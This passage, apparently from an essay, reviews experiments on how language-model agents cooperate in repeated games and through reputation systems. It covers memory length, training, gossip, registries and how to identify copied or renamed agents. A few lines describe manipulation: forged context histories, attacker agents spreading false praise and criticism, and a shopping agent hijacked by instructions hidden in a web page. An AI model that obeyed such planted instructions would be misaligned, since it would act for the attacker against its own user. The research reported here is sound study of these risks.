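In theory, remembering one round is enough to sustain cooperation, and a longer record shouldn't hurt, because a player can ignore it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested how language models use longer records. They had copies of seven open models, ranging in size from Mistral 7B to GPT-OSS-120B, play four games against one another for up to 500 rounds. They told the models that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another and that the goal was the highest long-run total. Depending on the condition, the models saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds, and in every condition the models wrote out their reasoning before each move. The researchers ran each combination three times.

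The prisoner's dilemma had the payoffs of the running example, after adding 1 and multiplying by 100. In the public goods game, three players each keep a point or put it in a pot, which grows by half and is split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name an amount from 2 to 5, and the lower claim wins a bonus at the other player's expense. The trust game rewards both players if one invests and the other shares the return, but the second player does better by keeping everything. The models cooperated in these percentages of moves in two of the games:

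| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, no history | 2 rounds | 80 rounds | Trust game, no history | 2 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.7 | 100 | 100 | 1.4 | 51.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 92.1 | 20.6 | 2.9 | 28.7 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 3.4 | 92.7 | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.0 | 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 50.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.4 | 100 | 100 | 1.6 | 45.0 | 2.2 |
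| Mistral 7B | 81.7 | 96.9 | 85.3 | 14.5 | 37.8 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 37.2 | 100 | 100 | 5.3 | 98.0 | 98.3 |

With no history, cooperation was below 15% for all seven models in the trust game and for six of them in the public goods game. Seeing one previous round raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma to at least 99% for all seven, which fits the idea that reciprocity needs very little memory.

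The no-history condition isn't a clean test of the zero-memory argument, though. The instructions still told each model that its partner would see its move in later rounds and might react to it, when the partner saw nothing either. A model that believed this had reason to think it was in the one-sided case, where cooperating can be worthwhile. Written reasoning also made a large difference. When the models had to answer without it, they cooperated in 87–100% of moves in the prisoner's dilemma with no history, but still in less than 10% of moves in the trust game. Without a record of past moves, the result seems to depend on the model's disposition and the game.

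Liu and colleagues report that cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, which they call the "memory curse". Cooperation usually peaked when the models saw five rounds or fewer. In one of the steepest declines, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma dropped from 92.1% to 20.6%, with most of the drop occurring by the time it could see five rounds. Gemma's average payoff in the trust game also fell steeply, from 8.59 to 5.19, not far above the 4 that two constant defectors would get.

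The count of 18 includes some much smaller changes, such as Mistral's fall from 37.8% to 34.8% in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game closest to the running example, five of the seven models almost always cooperated, whether they saw one round or 80. Still, the results show that giving agents more memory does not reliably make them better at cooperating.

### What in the record does the damage

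One possible explanation is that a longer record keeps old mistakes visible for longer. Suppose each player defects by accident in 1% of moves. A record of two rounds contains four moves, and about 4% of such records include an accidental defection. A record of 80 rounds contains 160 moves, and about 80% of such records include one. A player that won't cooperate while it can see any defection would rarely cooperate with the longer record, and its retaliation would add more defections for both players to see. A shorter record has some of the effect of forgiveness because old defections drop out of it sooner.

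To test whether the record's content or its length was responsible, Liu and colleagues still showed the models 80 rounds of the trust game but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose from 2.2% to 87.9% for Llama 4 Scout, from 6.9% to 97.4% for Llama 3.3 and from 9.5% to 84.0% for Gemma. It rose less for GPT-OSS-20B, to 36.3%, and for Mistral, to 45.4%. Most of this increase disappeared when the record contained 40 real rounds.

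So length alone isn't the problem. The invented rounds hid old defections, but they also gave Llama 4 Scout false evidence that its partner was trustworthy. When it saw only the two latest rounds, with nothing added, it cooperated in 45.0% of moves, about half as often as with the false record. Forging a context window can therefore make an agent cooperate more with an untrustworthy partner.

Liu and colleagues also counted words in some 378,000 passages of the models' written reasoning. As records grew, talk of risk and betrayal stayed roughly constant, while talk of trust and mutual benefit declined, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. To test whether such a decline causes defection or only accompanies it, they trained Mistral 7B further on 1,751 passages about the public goods game, chosen because they included reasoning about future rounds. With 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rose from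 50.3% to 99.9% in that game. It also rose in three games that the training hadn't covered, from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma and to 100% in the other two.

This is not strong evidence that looking ahead protects cooperation, because 98% of the passages used for training ended in a decision to cooperate. Liu and colleagues did not select the passages for this, and they acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the model may have learned mostly to cooperate. Tests in which the model plays copies of itself can't distinguish an agent that looks ahead and reciprocates from one that always gives, and an agent that always gives would lose heavily to a partner who noticed.

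Removing the written reasoning often increased cooperation too. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in four and unchanged in seven. Llama 3.3 cooperated in 6.9% of moves in the trust game when it reasoned in writing and in 100% when it didn't, an example Liu and colleagues chose because it was the model's largest gap. In the public goods game, Gemma's cooperation fell from 53% with reasoning to zero without it.

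Liu and colleagues also paired players with different amounts of memory. In the trust game, a copy of Llama 4 Scout that saw two rounds of history cooperated in 32.3% of moves, while its partner, which saw 80, cooperated in 4.2%. A player who cooperates alone in that game earns less than its partner in either role, so the player with the longer memory earned more than its partner. Yet two players with short memories cooperated far more than this pair did. Users who compare their agent's earnings with its partner's may therefore prefer long memories, even where everyone would do better with short ones.

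In *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors*, Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026) found a similar decline among 100 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. At each step, every agent played a prisoner's dilemma with all its neighbours and could move around a simulated two-dimensional space. Agents with no memory cooperated 90% of the time, compared with 26% for those that could recall their last encounter with each neighbour and 8% for those that could recall three. The agents had randomly assigned personality scores, which made some of them disagreeable or anxious. Without these personalities, cooperation fell much less, from 96% with no memory to 51% with three remembered encounters.

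The agents that cooperated at high rates with no memory could still see what each neighbour was currently doing, which is about all that tit-for-tat uses, and could leave defectors. Their cooperation is therefore not a clear counterexample to the zero-memory argument. Each agent also made a single choice that applied to all its neighbours, so retaliating for one remembered bad encounter hurt neighbours who had always helped. This may be why remembering three encounters did so much harm here, when two or three visible rounds were close to ideal for most of the pairs in *The Memory Curse*.

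### How training changes the effect

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines which stage of training makes models sensitive to long records. It compares three versions of seven families of small open models: base models, trained only to predict text; fine-tuned models, also trained on example answers; and aligned models, trained further on preferences or rewards. Each version played copies of itself for 200 rounds while seeing either the last two rounds or the last 40. Across six games, the longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in the fine-tuned models and 11 in the aligned ones. Most of the added sensitivity was already there after fine-tuning.

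This might mean that training makes models less forgiving, or that it makes them better at using what they read. In the donation game with 40 visible rounds, the base models cooperated 53–54% of the time whether the donor gave up a little or a lot relative to what the recipient gained. A model choosing almost at random would behave like this, and a longer record would hardly affect it. Some of the base models did respond to history, so randomness can't fully explain the result. Either way, the models whose behaviour matters in practice are the assistants that companies sell, and all of them have gone through this kind of training.

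### Whether models respond to the chance of another round

The threshold w > c/b suggests that a sensible player should cooperate less as the end of the game gets closer. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this by asking five of them directly what they would do in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each model was asked these five questions 50 times.

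All five models nearly always cooperated in the first round and after rounds in which both players had cooperated, but they responded differently to defection. OpenAI's GPT-4o defected after any round without mutual cooperation, a strategy called Grim. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 defected after a round in which its partner had exploited it, but otherwise cooperated, even after mutual defection. This strategy, called Forgiver, restores cooperation quickly, but a partner who always defects can exploit it. In the running example, that partner gets the full benefit of 2 in one round and 0 in the next, when Forgiver punishes it, and then the pattern repeats. The partner's average of 1 equals what it would earn by cooperating, but because the 2 comes first, any chance that the game will end makes defecting slightly better.

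Pal and colleagues then told the models that another round would follow with a probability of 0.99, 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4 used Forgiver at all four probabilities. Llama 3.3 always used Grim, which did no harm because Grim remained a Nash equilibrium at each probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations when the probability was lower, as theory suggests, but their strategies were never equilibria.

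Models also responded unevenly in other experiments. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which the chance of another round fell from 90% to 75% and then to 25%. Google's Gemini became less forgiving and ended up always defecting. OpenAI's model became more forgiving and ended up always cooperating, although a selfish player should defect when another round is unlikely.

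*Coopshift* directly compares how models play when they see identical records of past play but are told either that this is the last round or that there is a 99% chance of another. In the donation game they cooperated 61% of the time in the last round and 64% when another was likely. In the public goods game the rates were 74% and 73%. Cooperation clearly increased only in a game about restraint in using a shared resource, from 44% to 59%. Seeing the record also reduced contributions to the public good in a declared final round, by 12 to 16 points on average, although nobody could gain by punishing a partner then. These models seem to retaliate habitually, without calculating whether retaliation will change anything.

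When the number of rounds is announced in advance, behaviour depends on the model. In Pal and colleagues' games, which were announced as lasting exactly ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. The other four models cooperated to the end, as the Claude Opus models often did in Affonso's experiments.

A short instruction can affect cooperation more than the length of the game. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to almost always defecting. A request to think about fair outcomes made all five models forgiving. A principal who tells a model to maximize its own points, intending only to get a good result, could lose the gains from a long relationship.

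The threshold still matters, because evolution doesn't require anyone to calculate w. A bird that returns favours has presumably never estimated the chance of meeting its neighbour again, but if such meetings are common, birds like it may leave more offspring. Similarly, even if models mostly act from habit, w can determine which habits succeed, and so which models people keep.

### Selection among models that meet repeatedly

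Pal and colleagues ran tournaments with the strategies they had recorded, and Claude's Forgiver came first in 12 of 15 when strategies could also play copies of themselves. A constant defector could exploit Forgiver, but there were none among its opponents, so its success depended on which strategies entered.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, also let the mix of models change. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model in four social dilemmas, including the running example with 1 added to each payoff. They instructed every model to maximise its own points. In single games, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. In the repeated version, the same two models played each other with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and they could see the last three rounds. The average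 payoff rose from 0.07 in single games to 0.59 in repeated ones, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

Tewolde and colleagues then applied replicator dynamics to these payoffs, starting with equal shares of the six models and running 1,000 steps. In single games, where the models had no memory and cooperated little to begin with, the cooperative models died out and the average payoff fell to 0.02. In repeated games, where the models could remember three rounds, selection favoured cooperation and the average payoff rose to 0.99.

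This is about as direct a test as exists of whether cooperation can evolve among language models with a little memory, and it did evolve. The test favored cooperation in one respect, because selection could only choose among six existing models, while a real market would also let somebody enter with an agent built to exploit the winners. Selection was also calculated from payoffs in earlier matches, and no actual users switched models.

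Tewolde and colleagues found that in the prisoner's dilemma, changing the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9, or the visible record between two and four rounds, made little difference. This is a weak test of the 1/2 threshold, because all three probabilities they tried were above it. A proper test would use probabilities on both sides of the threshold, such as 0.3 and 0.7, and then apply selection among the models.

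### How far the results apply to frontier models

The evidence for the memory curse comes mostly from open models that are much less capable than today's best. Greater ability might remove the problem, but size alone did not protect GPT-OSS-120B in every game. It avoided the collapse that its smaller relative suffered in the prisoner's dilemma. But as its record grew from two rounds to 80, its cooperation rate fell from 92.7% to 7.3% in the trust game and from 75.4% to 4.0% in the public goods game.

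None of the experiments with more capable models varied the length of the record between two and 80 rounds. The four-round limit in *CoopEval* is too short to reveal a decline that may take ten or 20 rounds. Pal and colleagues found one small hint of an effect when they showed models the last two rounds instead of one. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the more forgiving models, now defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that. The other four models still cooperated.

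Results for one developer's models may also be a poor guide to another's. Affonso found large gaps in cooperation rates between developers, while the rates of Anthropic's four frontier models were within 2.5 points of one another. A company would therefore have to test the model it plans to use, with the instructions and length of record the model will have in practice.

The form of the record may matter as much as its length. The agents in these experiments mostly read a list of moves, whereas ChatGPT and similar products store written summaries. Two summaries of the same 80 dealings could read "cooperated 78 times out of 80" and "has cheated us before", and the next instance would probably behave very differently depending on which one it read. A written summary can also preserve a defection for longer. An agent that sees only the last two rounds can no longer see a defection after two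 more dealings, but a sentence about it in a memory file stays until somebody removes it.

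## Reputation when the record is kept outside the agent

If a buyer notes in its own memory file that a supplier cheated, the note protects only that buyer. If other buyers can read the note, the supplier could lose their business too, so it has a reason to treat even a one-time customer well. This is indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others. It depends on a record that many agents can read, but no agent has to store that record in its own memory.

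### How widely a record must be known

Suppose that nobody meets the same partner twice. In each round, both players in a pair may pay c to give the other b, and each knows the other's record with probability q. A discriminating player helps unless it knows that its partner is a defector. *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* gives the payoffs for two-choice games in general. In the donation game, a player's average payoff per round is:

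| | Partner discriminates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player discriminates | b − c | −(1 − q)c |
| Player always defects | (1 − q)b | 0 |

If nearly everyone discriminates, a defector gets help only from partners who don't know its record. It does worse than the others when b − c is greater than (1 − q)b, which simplifies to

q > c/b.

In the running example, more than half of an agent's partners must know its record.

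The table describes the limit of many rounds. A newcomer has no record, so even a defector collects b from its first partner. If another round follows with probability w, the condition becomes wq > c/b, which has the same form as the condition for tit-for-tat with an unreliable memory. As w approaches 1, the first round matters less and the condition approaches q > c/b.

Like tit-for-tat, discriminating players do badly when they are rare. With q = 0.8 and many rounds, they earn more than defectors only once they make up over a quarter of the population.

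### When refusing a defector looks like defecting

The table assumes that a discriminating player keeps its good reputation when it refuses a defector, but that depends on how others judge the refusal.

The simplest rule is image scoring, which judges agents by their acts alone. A score rises by one when an agent helps and falls by one when it refuses. Suppose agent C has just refused a cooperative partner. Agent A meets C, sees this, and refuses to help. Agent B then meets A and looks only at A's latest act, which was a refusal, so B refuses A. A saved 1 by punishing C but lost the 2 that B would have given, so A would have done better to help C.

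If B knows A's record with probability q, A saves c by refusing C but loses qb on average. Refusing therefore benefits A only when q is below c/b, which is exactly when reputation is too weak to sustain cooperation. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this problem the "Achilles heel" of image scoring. An agent with a long record of helping can refuse occasionally without losing its good standing, but each refusal still lowers its score.

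Helping everybody would avoid the problem but is unstable, as Vallinder and Hughes (2024) explain in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Among cooperators, an agent that always helps earns as much as one that refuses to help defectors, so nothing stops unconditional helpers from spreading. Once few agents refuse defectors, defecting becomes advantageous again.

Under the standing rule, observers also consider whether a refusal was justified. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it by refusing to help a partner in good standing, but not by refusing one in bad standing. B now checks C's standing as well as A's act, sees that A's refusal was justified, and helps A, who has saved 1 and still receives 2. Theorists have identified eight rules of this kind, the "leading eight", that can keep cooperation stable when every reputation is either good or bad. All of them let a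 good agent refuse a bad one without losing its good reputation.

People don't seem to excuse justified refusals. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment in which each group secretly included a player instructed to refuse everyone. Players who refused this person were later refused themselves, almost as often as image scoring predicts and much more often than standing predicts. The review's explanation is that standing needs too much information. To judge A's refusal of C, B must know C's standing, which may depend on whether an earlier refusal by C was justified, and so on. If B can find each entry 90% of the time, it can follow a chain of three entries only 73% of the time. A total score is less precise, but a few missing entries hardly change it.

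### Why the agent need not remember

A computer system can follow such a chain more easily than a person. When A refuses C, a registry could check C's standing, determine whether the refusal was justified, and store the result as one word next to A's name. The next agent to meet A would need to read only that word.

*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* contrasts direct reciprocity, which relies on individual memories, with indirect reciprocity, which relies on a group's collective memory. This difference is crucial for stateless agents because the collective memory can be stored outside them, in a registry, a set of customer reviews, or a few lines that software adds to the prompt. An instance that has never dealt with anyone can read that its partner is in good standing and act on that. Someone else can record what the instance does, and the next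 partner can read the entry after the instance has ended. Neither side has to remember anything, so a lack of memory does not by itself rule out indirect reciprocity.

The information still has to reach the agent before it chooses. Vallinder and Hughes point out that among people, q tends to fall as a population grows, because gossip reaches a smaller share of it. A registry avoids this problem because looking up one account among a million takes about as much effort as looking up one among a hundred. But q is the chance that someone records the deal, the software finds the entry, and the entry is in the context window when the agent decides. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, q is about 51%, barely above the threshold in the running example.

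The entries must also be mostly accurate. Suppose a share e of them are wrong, with helpers and defectors equally likely to be misrecorded. Helping then raises an agent's chance of getting help by q(1 − 2e) instead of q, and the condition becomes q(1 − 2e) > c/b. Even if every partner reads the record, cooperation in the running example fails once a quarter of the entries are wrong. If only 80% of partners read it, the limit is just under 19%.

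Honest reporting isn't guaranteed either. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that truthful reports can be part of an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates. In their proof, the reporting agent's payoff doesn't depend on its report, so it gains nothing from lying or from telling the truth. A small bribe or a wish to harm a competitor could therefore be enough to make it lie.

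Finally, somebody has to bear the consequences of a bad record. As with direct reciprocity, this is the account and its principal, not the instance, and they escape if the account can return under another name. Even a principal who does bear the consequences may not notice them. For example, a company that rates its sales agents by today's revenue could keep the one that is ruining the company's reputation.

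### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes ran an early test of whether indirect reciprocity can evolve among language models. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o, all of which have since been replaced by their developers. Twelve agents running the same model each started with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, half of them could give away any part of what they had, and the recipient got twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, and the agents weren't told how many rounds there would be.

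Before playing, each agent wrote its strategy in one sentence. The six richest agents survived to the next generation, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment for ten generations and repeated it five times for each model.

The design comes close to a stateless agent with an outside record. The prompt for each donation contained the donor's strategy, both players' resources and a short trace of past behaviour, but no list of the donor's own earlier dealings. The trace gave the share the recipient had donated when it was last the donor, the share its partner in that deal had donated before that, and the same for that partner's previous partner.

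Cooperation increased over the generations only with Claude. In each model's best run, the average donation rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. Two of Claude's five runs failed, and in those the first generation gave away an average of 44% and 47% of its resources, compared with 50% to 54% in the three successful runs. This fits the theoretical result that discriminating players need a large enough share to get started, although the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting donations by chance one time in ten.

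In the experiment, successful strategies survived and new agents learned from them, as evolution requires, but selection may not explain all of the increase in cooperation. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors they had learned from, while GPT-4o's were less so. Cooperation could therefore have risen partly because Claude tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them. The experiment also didn't include the hardest test for any reputation system, an outsider with a strategy designed to exploit the group.

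In another version, donors could give up some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude almost never used this option, yet its groups ended up richer on average. Gemini punished in about 14% of encounters, and its groups ended up much poorer.

### Gossip among self-interested agents

Zhu and colleagues removed the central source of information and let agents report on each other. After each donation decision, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The prompts told every agent to maximise its own long-run payoff, and no pair met twice. Helping cost 1 and gave the recipient 5. The table shows how often eight models cooperated when they expected the game to continue indefinitely:

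| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The study also tests the theoretical threshold better than the repeated games in *CoopEval* did. Zhu and colleagues use a discount factor, the share of its value a payoff keeps for each round of delay, which plays the same role as w. If the public messages are reliable, cooperation can be an equilibrium when this factor is at least c/b, here 0.2. OpenAI's o4-mini cooperated 97% of the time with a factor of 0.5 and 1% with a factor of 0.1. For the reasoning version of DeepSeek, the rate fell from 80% at the higher factor to zero at the lower one. GPT-4o Mini almost always cooperated in both cases,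 so it was evidently not weighing future payoffs against present ones.

When the prompt announced a fixed number of rounds, gossip did little to increase cooperation among the reasoning models. A selfish agent defects in the last round, so it has no reason to protect its reputation in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Some of the chat models kept cooperating anyway.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of false gossip by adding two attackers that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticized everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than the attackers. The regular agents compared public messages with their own experience and gave less weight to reports that didn't match it.

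That defence is weaker for a stateless agent. The agents in this study could check gossip against a private history of their own dealings. An instance that sees only public messages can look for contradictions among them, but two liars who agree may look more credible than one honest victim. The registry's operator would have to do the checking instead, for example by accepting reports only from accounts that took part in the reported deal.

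The content of the messages also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written gossip with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told that 1 was good. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than with written gossip. After a defection, 74.5% of the reasoning models' messages were harsh criticism, while 77.3% of the chat models' messages were neutral. The next agent can learn what happened from a neutral message, but has to work out how to respond.

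### How much of the work gossip does

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, built a system called RepuNet in which agents rate each other, gossip, and choose whom to stay in contact with. Each agent has a database containing a written opinion of other agents and a score from −1 to 1. The researchers tested 20 agents running GPT-4o mini, some with selfish and some with public-spirited personalities, in three settings: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and investments that a partner could fail to repay as agreed. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The cooperation rates over the last five rounds were:

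| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Ratings without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without ratings | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Written ratings made a very large difference, but adding gossip to them contributed only two to four more points. Without gossip, an agent's opinions came entirely from its own dealings, so most of the improvement looks like direct reciprocity combined with the freedom to leave bad partners, rather than indirect reciprocity. In a group of 20, agents can soon learn about one another first-hand. Gossip would probably matter more in a large market, where most partners are strangers.

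The gossip was also not very informative. Ren and colleagues analysed its tone in the energy-saving setting and found that about 90% of it was positive. Praise helps an agent find good partners, but if a system rarely records bad behaviour, agents can't easily tell a defector from a newcomer.

For stateless agents, the ratings may still be the more useful result, because RepuNet stores them outside the model.

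### Why some models ignore a good record

In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (October 2026), de Melo, Feng and colleagues reported how three newer reasoning models respond to a partner's reputation. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20-round games of the prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner. The prompt described the partner as cooperative, competitive or unknown. The partner followed either a generous strategy or an extortionate one, which cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating. A picture of the partner's face showed its reaction to each round. Each model played ten games under each of the 18 combinations of reputation, strategy and facial reaction.

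The models cooperated in 61.9% of rounds with partners who had a good reputation and in 41.5% with those who had a bad one. The partner's behavior mattered far more, with cooperation at 91.2% with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. The facial expressions had no clear overall effect, although they had influenced an older group of models.

Averages over 20 rounds may understate how much reputation matters to a stateless agent. After a few moves, the models had better evidence than a reputation label, but a stateless agent that meets a stranger once has only the label. The last round gives some idea of how differently models use the label. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, whatever the label. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner's reputation was good, but not if it was bad.

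Other experiments had the opposite result. Tewolde and colleagues found that when partners changed every round, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. This may be partly because partners lacked a history only in the first round, before anyone had defected.

The two studies also gave models different reasons to care about a partner's record. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, the partner stayed for 20 rounds, so a good reputation suggested that the partner would return a favour. The reputation label came from a supposed questionnaire, and no later partner would see what the model itself had done. The experiment therefore shows that models use reputation to predict a partner's behaviour, but it doesn't test whether they help to protect their own reputation.

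When a partner leaves after one round, its good record no longer indicates that it will repay help. A selfish agent then helps only to improve its own record, and under image scoring it earns the same credit whoever it helps. It has reason to favour good partners only if others will excuse it for refusing bad ones. A model that tries to maximise its own points, and sees no sign that others excuse such refusals, may have no reason to treat a cooperative partner better than a stranger.

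The gossip study included much of what was missing. Its prompt reminded donors that the recipient would post a permanent public message about them, and the messages contained judgements of past behaviour. This may be why its agents cooperated so much more, though recipients also gained more relative to what donors gave up, and each group ran on a single model.

### Records that models cannot use

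A fuller record should help agents tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. Vallinder and Hughes considered showing donors everything that had happened, but settled on the three-step trace because the models they tried informally could not use that much information. Cutting the trace to one step weakened the rise in cooperation for Claude and removed it for Gemini, so information about partners' partners seemed to help.

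Tewolde and colleagues found the reverse with newer models, which cooperated somewhat less when the record included what partners' earlier partners had done. The format may explain the difference, because a chain of three donations is much easier to read than a branching history of several players' moves. The result also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that long records often reduce cooperation even between two players.

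Groups make the problem harder. In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for rules that keep cooperation stable when three or more players contribute to a common pot. The most robust rules share a principle: help if all the others are in good standing, and stop if one is not. One wrong entry can therefore make the other members stop helping, which hurts the whole group. If 5% of good agents wrongly appear as bad, an agent with two partners will see at least one bad mark about 10% of the time, and an agent with nine partners about 37% of the time. Wei and colleagues also found that language models became more inclined to punish when given more information about the others, but did not follow the full principle.

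A registry that does the judging in advance would spare agents most of this work, but its operator would have to choose a rule, or a model to apply one. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, to judge people who had helped or refused somebody. Nearly all the models judged helping a good person as good and refusing one as bad, but their judgments of people who refused someone with a bad reputation varied. Most models fell between image scoring and standing, and newer versions tended to be closer to standing.

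Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 players who judged one another by these rules, with each act of help giving the recipient five times what the helper gave up. When everyone shared the same public reputations, average cooperation was about 51% under image scoring and 75% under standing. It reached 96% under stern judging, a stricter rule under which players also condemn those who help a bad partner. Only Llama 3.3 70B judged roughly this way. Telling models to maximise cooperation moved them towards image scoring, the less effective of the two common rules.

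The ranking changed when each player kept its own private opinions. Cooperation under Llama's strict rule fell almost to zero, while the rule used by Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was close to image scoring, still supported a moderate amount. If A refuses C, and observers disagree about whether C is bad, they will also disagree about A, and then about anyone who helps or refuses A. Image scoring is less vulnerable because observers need to agree only on what A did. Agents that share one registry can benefit from a rule that excuses justified refusals, while agents that rely on separate records may do better with a simple count of who helped.

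## What a reputation attaches to when agents can be copied, reset and renamed

Every record of who helped and who refused has to be attached to a name. This works for people because a name refers to one body, which remembers what it did, owns things and can't easily become somebody else. An AI agent has no such body. The instance that broke an agreement may end within the hour, while a new instance may read its memory file, the developer may replace the model, and the owner may open a second account. The record of the broken agreement could be attached to the instance, the memory file, the model, the account or the owner, and the choice affects what the record can be used for.

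### Two jobs for one name

A reputation gives its holder a reason to behave well and helps partners predict what the holder will do next. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) separates these roles by studying reputation as a motive for good behaviour and setting aside models in which it signals a seller's underlying skill. For a human seller, the distinction often matters little because the person who suffers from a bad record is also the person who acts next.

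Holding someone to account for an AI agent's behaviour and predicting that behaviour can require different records. Accountability requires a record tied to whoever loses out when partners stop helping, while prediction requires one tied to whatever produces the behaviour, which is some combination of weights, instructions and memory.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, draw a related legal distinction between thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each action to a human who can answer for it. Thick identity identifies the agent itself, meaning whatever set of AI components pursues one coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalize it. They illustrate the need for thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves, Betty, who doesn't care about Anna, has no reason to behave. If instead both twins are happy as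 long as one of them succeeds, punishing either one alone fails because the other can still succeed.

### What a record could follow

| A record attached to | Holds someone to account | Predicts the next action |
|---|---|---|
| One instance | Only until its session ends | Well, within the session |
| Stored memory | Not by itself, since anyone who holds it can copy or delete it | Partly |
| A model version | Poorly, since unrelated customers share it | Partly, as instructions and memory also matter |
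| An account | Yes, if replacing the account is costly | Only while the model, instructions and memory stay the same |
| A principal | Yes, if partners can identify it | Weakly, since it may run very different agents |

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying individual instances, which for a chatbot means roughly one chat session. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page and takes over a shopping agent that reads it. A warning about that instance protects its partners without casting doubt on every other agent that runs the same model. But the warning can't deter the instance after the session ends, because the instance no longer exists.

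A record kept for a whole model helps a partner decide how to treat an agent it hasn't met before. If agents running that model usually defect in the opening round, the partner can be careful with the next one. Using the record to punish all of the model's agents would mostly hurt customers who did nothing wrong, although it might push the developer to act if enough of them left.

The principal is the hardest of the five to replace. A company that told its purchasing agent to squeeze suppliers can't escape its record by switching models. But the same company may also run a patient customer service agent, and the purchasing agent's record would be a poor guide to how that agent behaves.

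A reputation attached to an account can mislead partners when the owner changes the model behind it. Suppose an account's agent has cooperated in 50 of 100 recorded deals, and the owner then switches from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, which cooperated only about 6% of the time in Affonso's games. If the new agent cooperates at the same rate, it will do so about once in its next 20 deals. The account's record will then be 51 out of 120, or about 43%, and partners who rely on that figure will give far too much.

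The record still gives the owner a reason to test a new model before putting an old name on it, because the owner will lose business as bad entries accumulate. Partners could predict the agent's behavior better if the record showed when the model changed. Chan and colleagues suggest a similar measure, an identifier with one part for the system and one for the instance, where the system part changes whenever the underlying model does. This works only if someone knows that the model has changed, but Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) note in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* that companies update commercial models without notice under the same name.

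### How much behaviour moves with a memory

Alisch and colleagues also measured the effect of changing an agent's memory but not its model. Fifty agents running the open model Qwen3.5-122B posted and messaged on three simulated social platforms. Each had a fixed written persona and a memory it wrote itself. In one run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. This agent scored far outside the others' range on a set of personality and behaviour tests. The researchers then replaced the memories in saved copies of twenty ordinary agents with the authoritarian agent's memory and tested them again.

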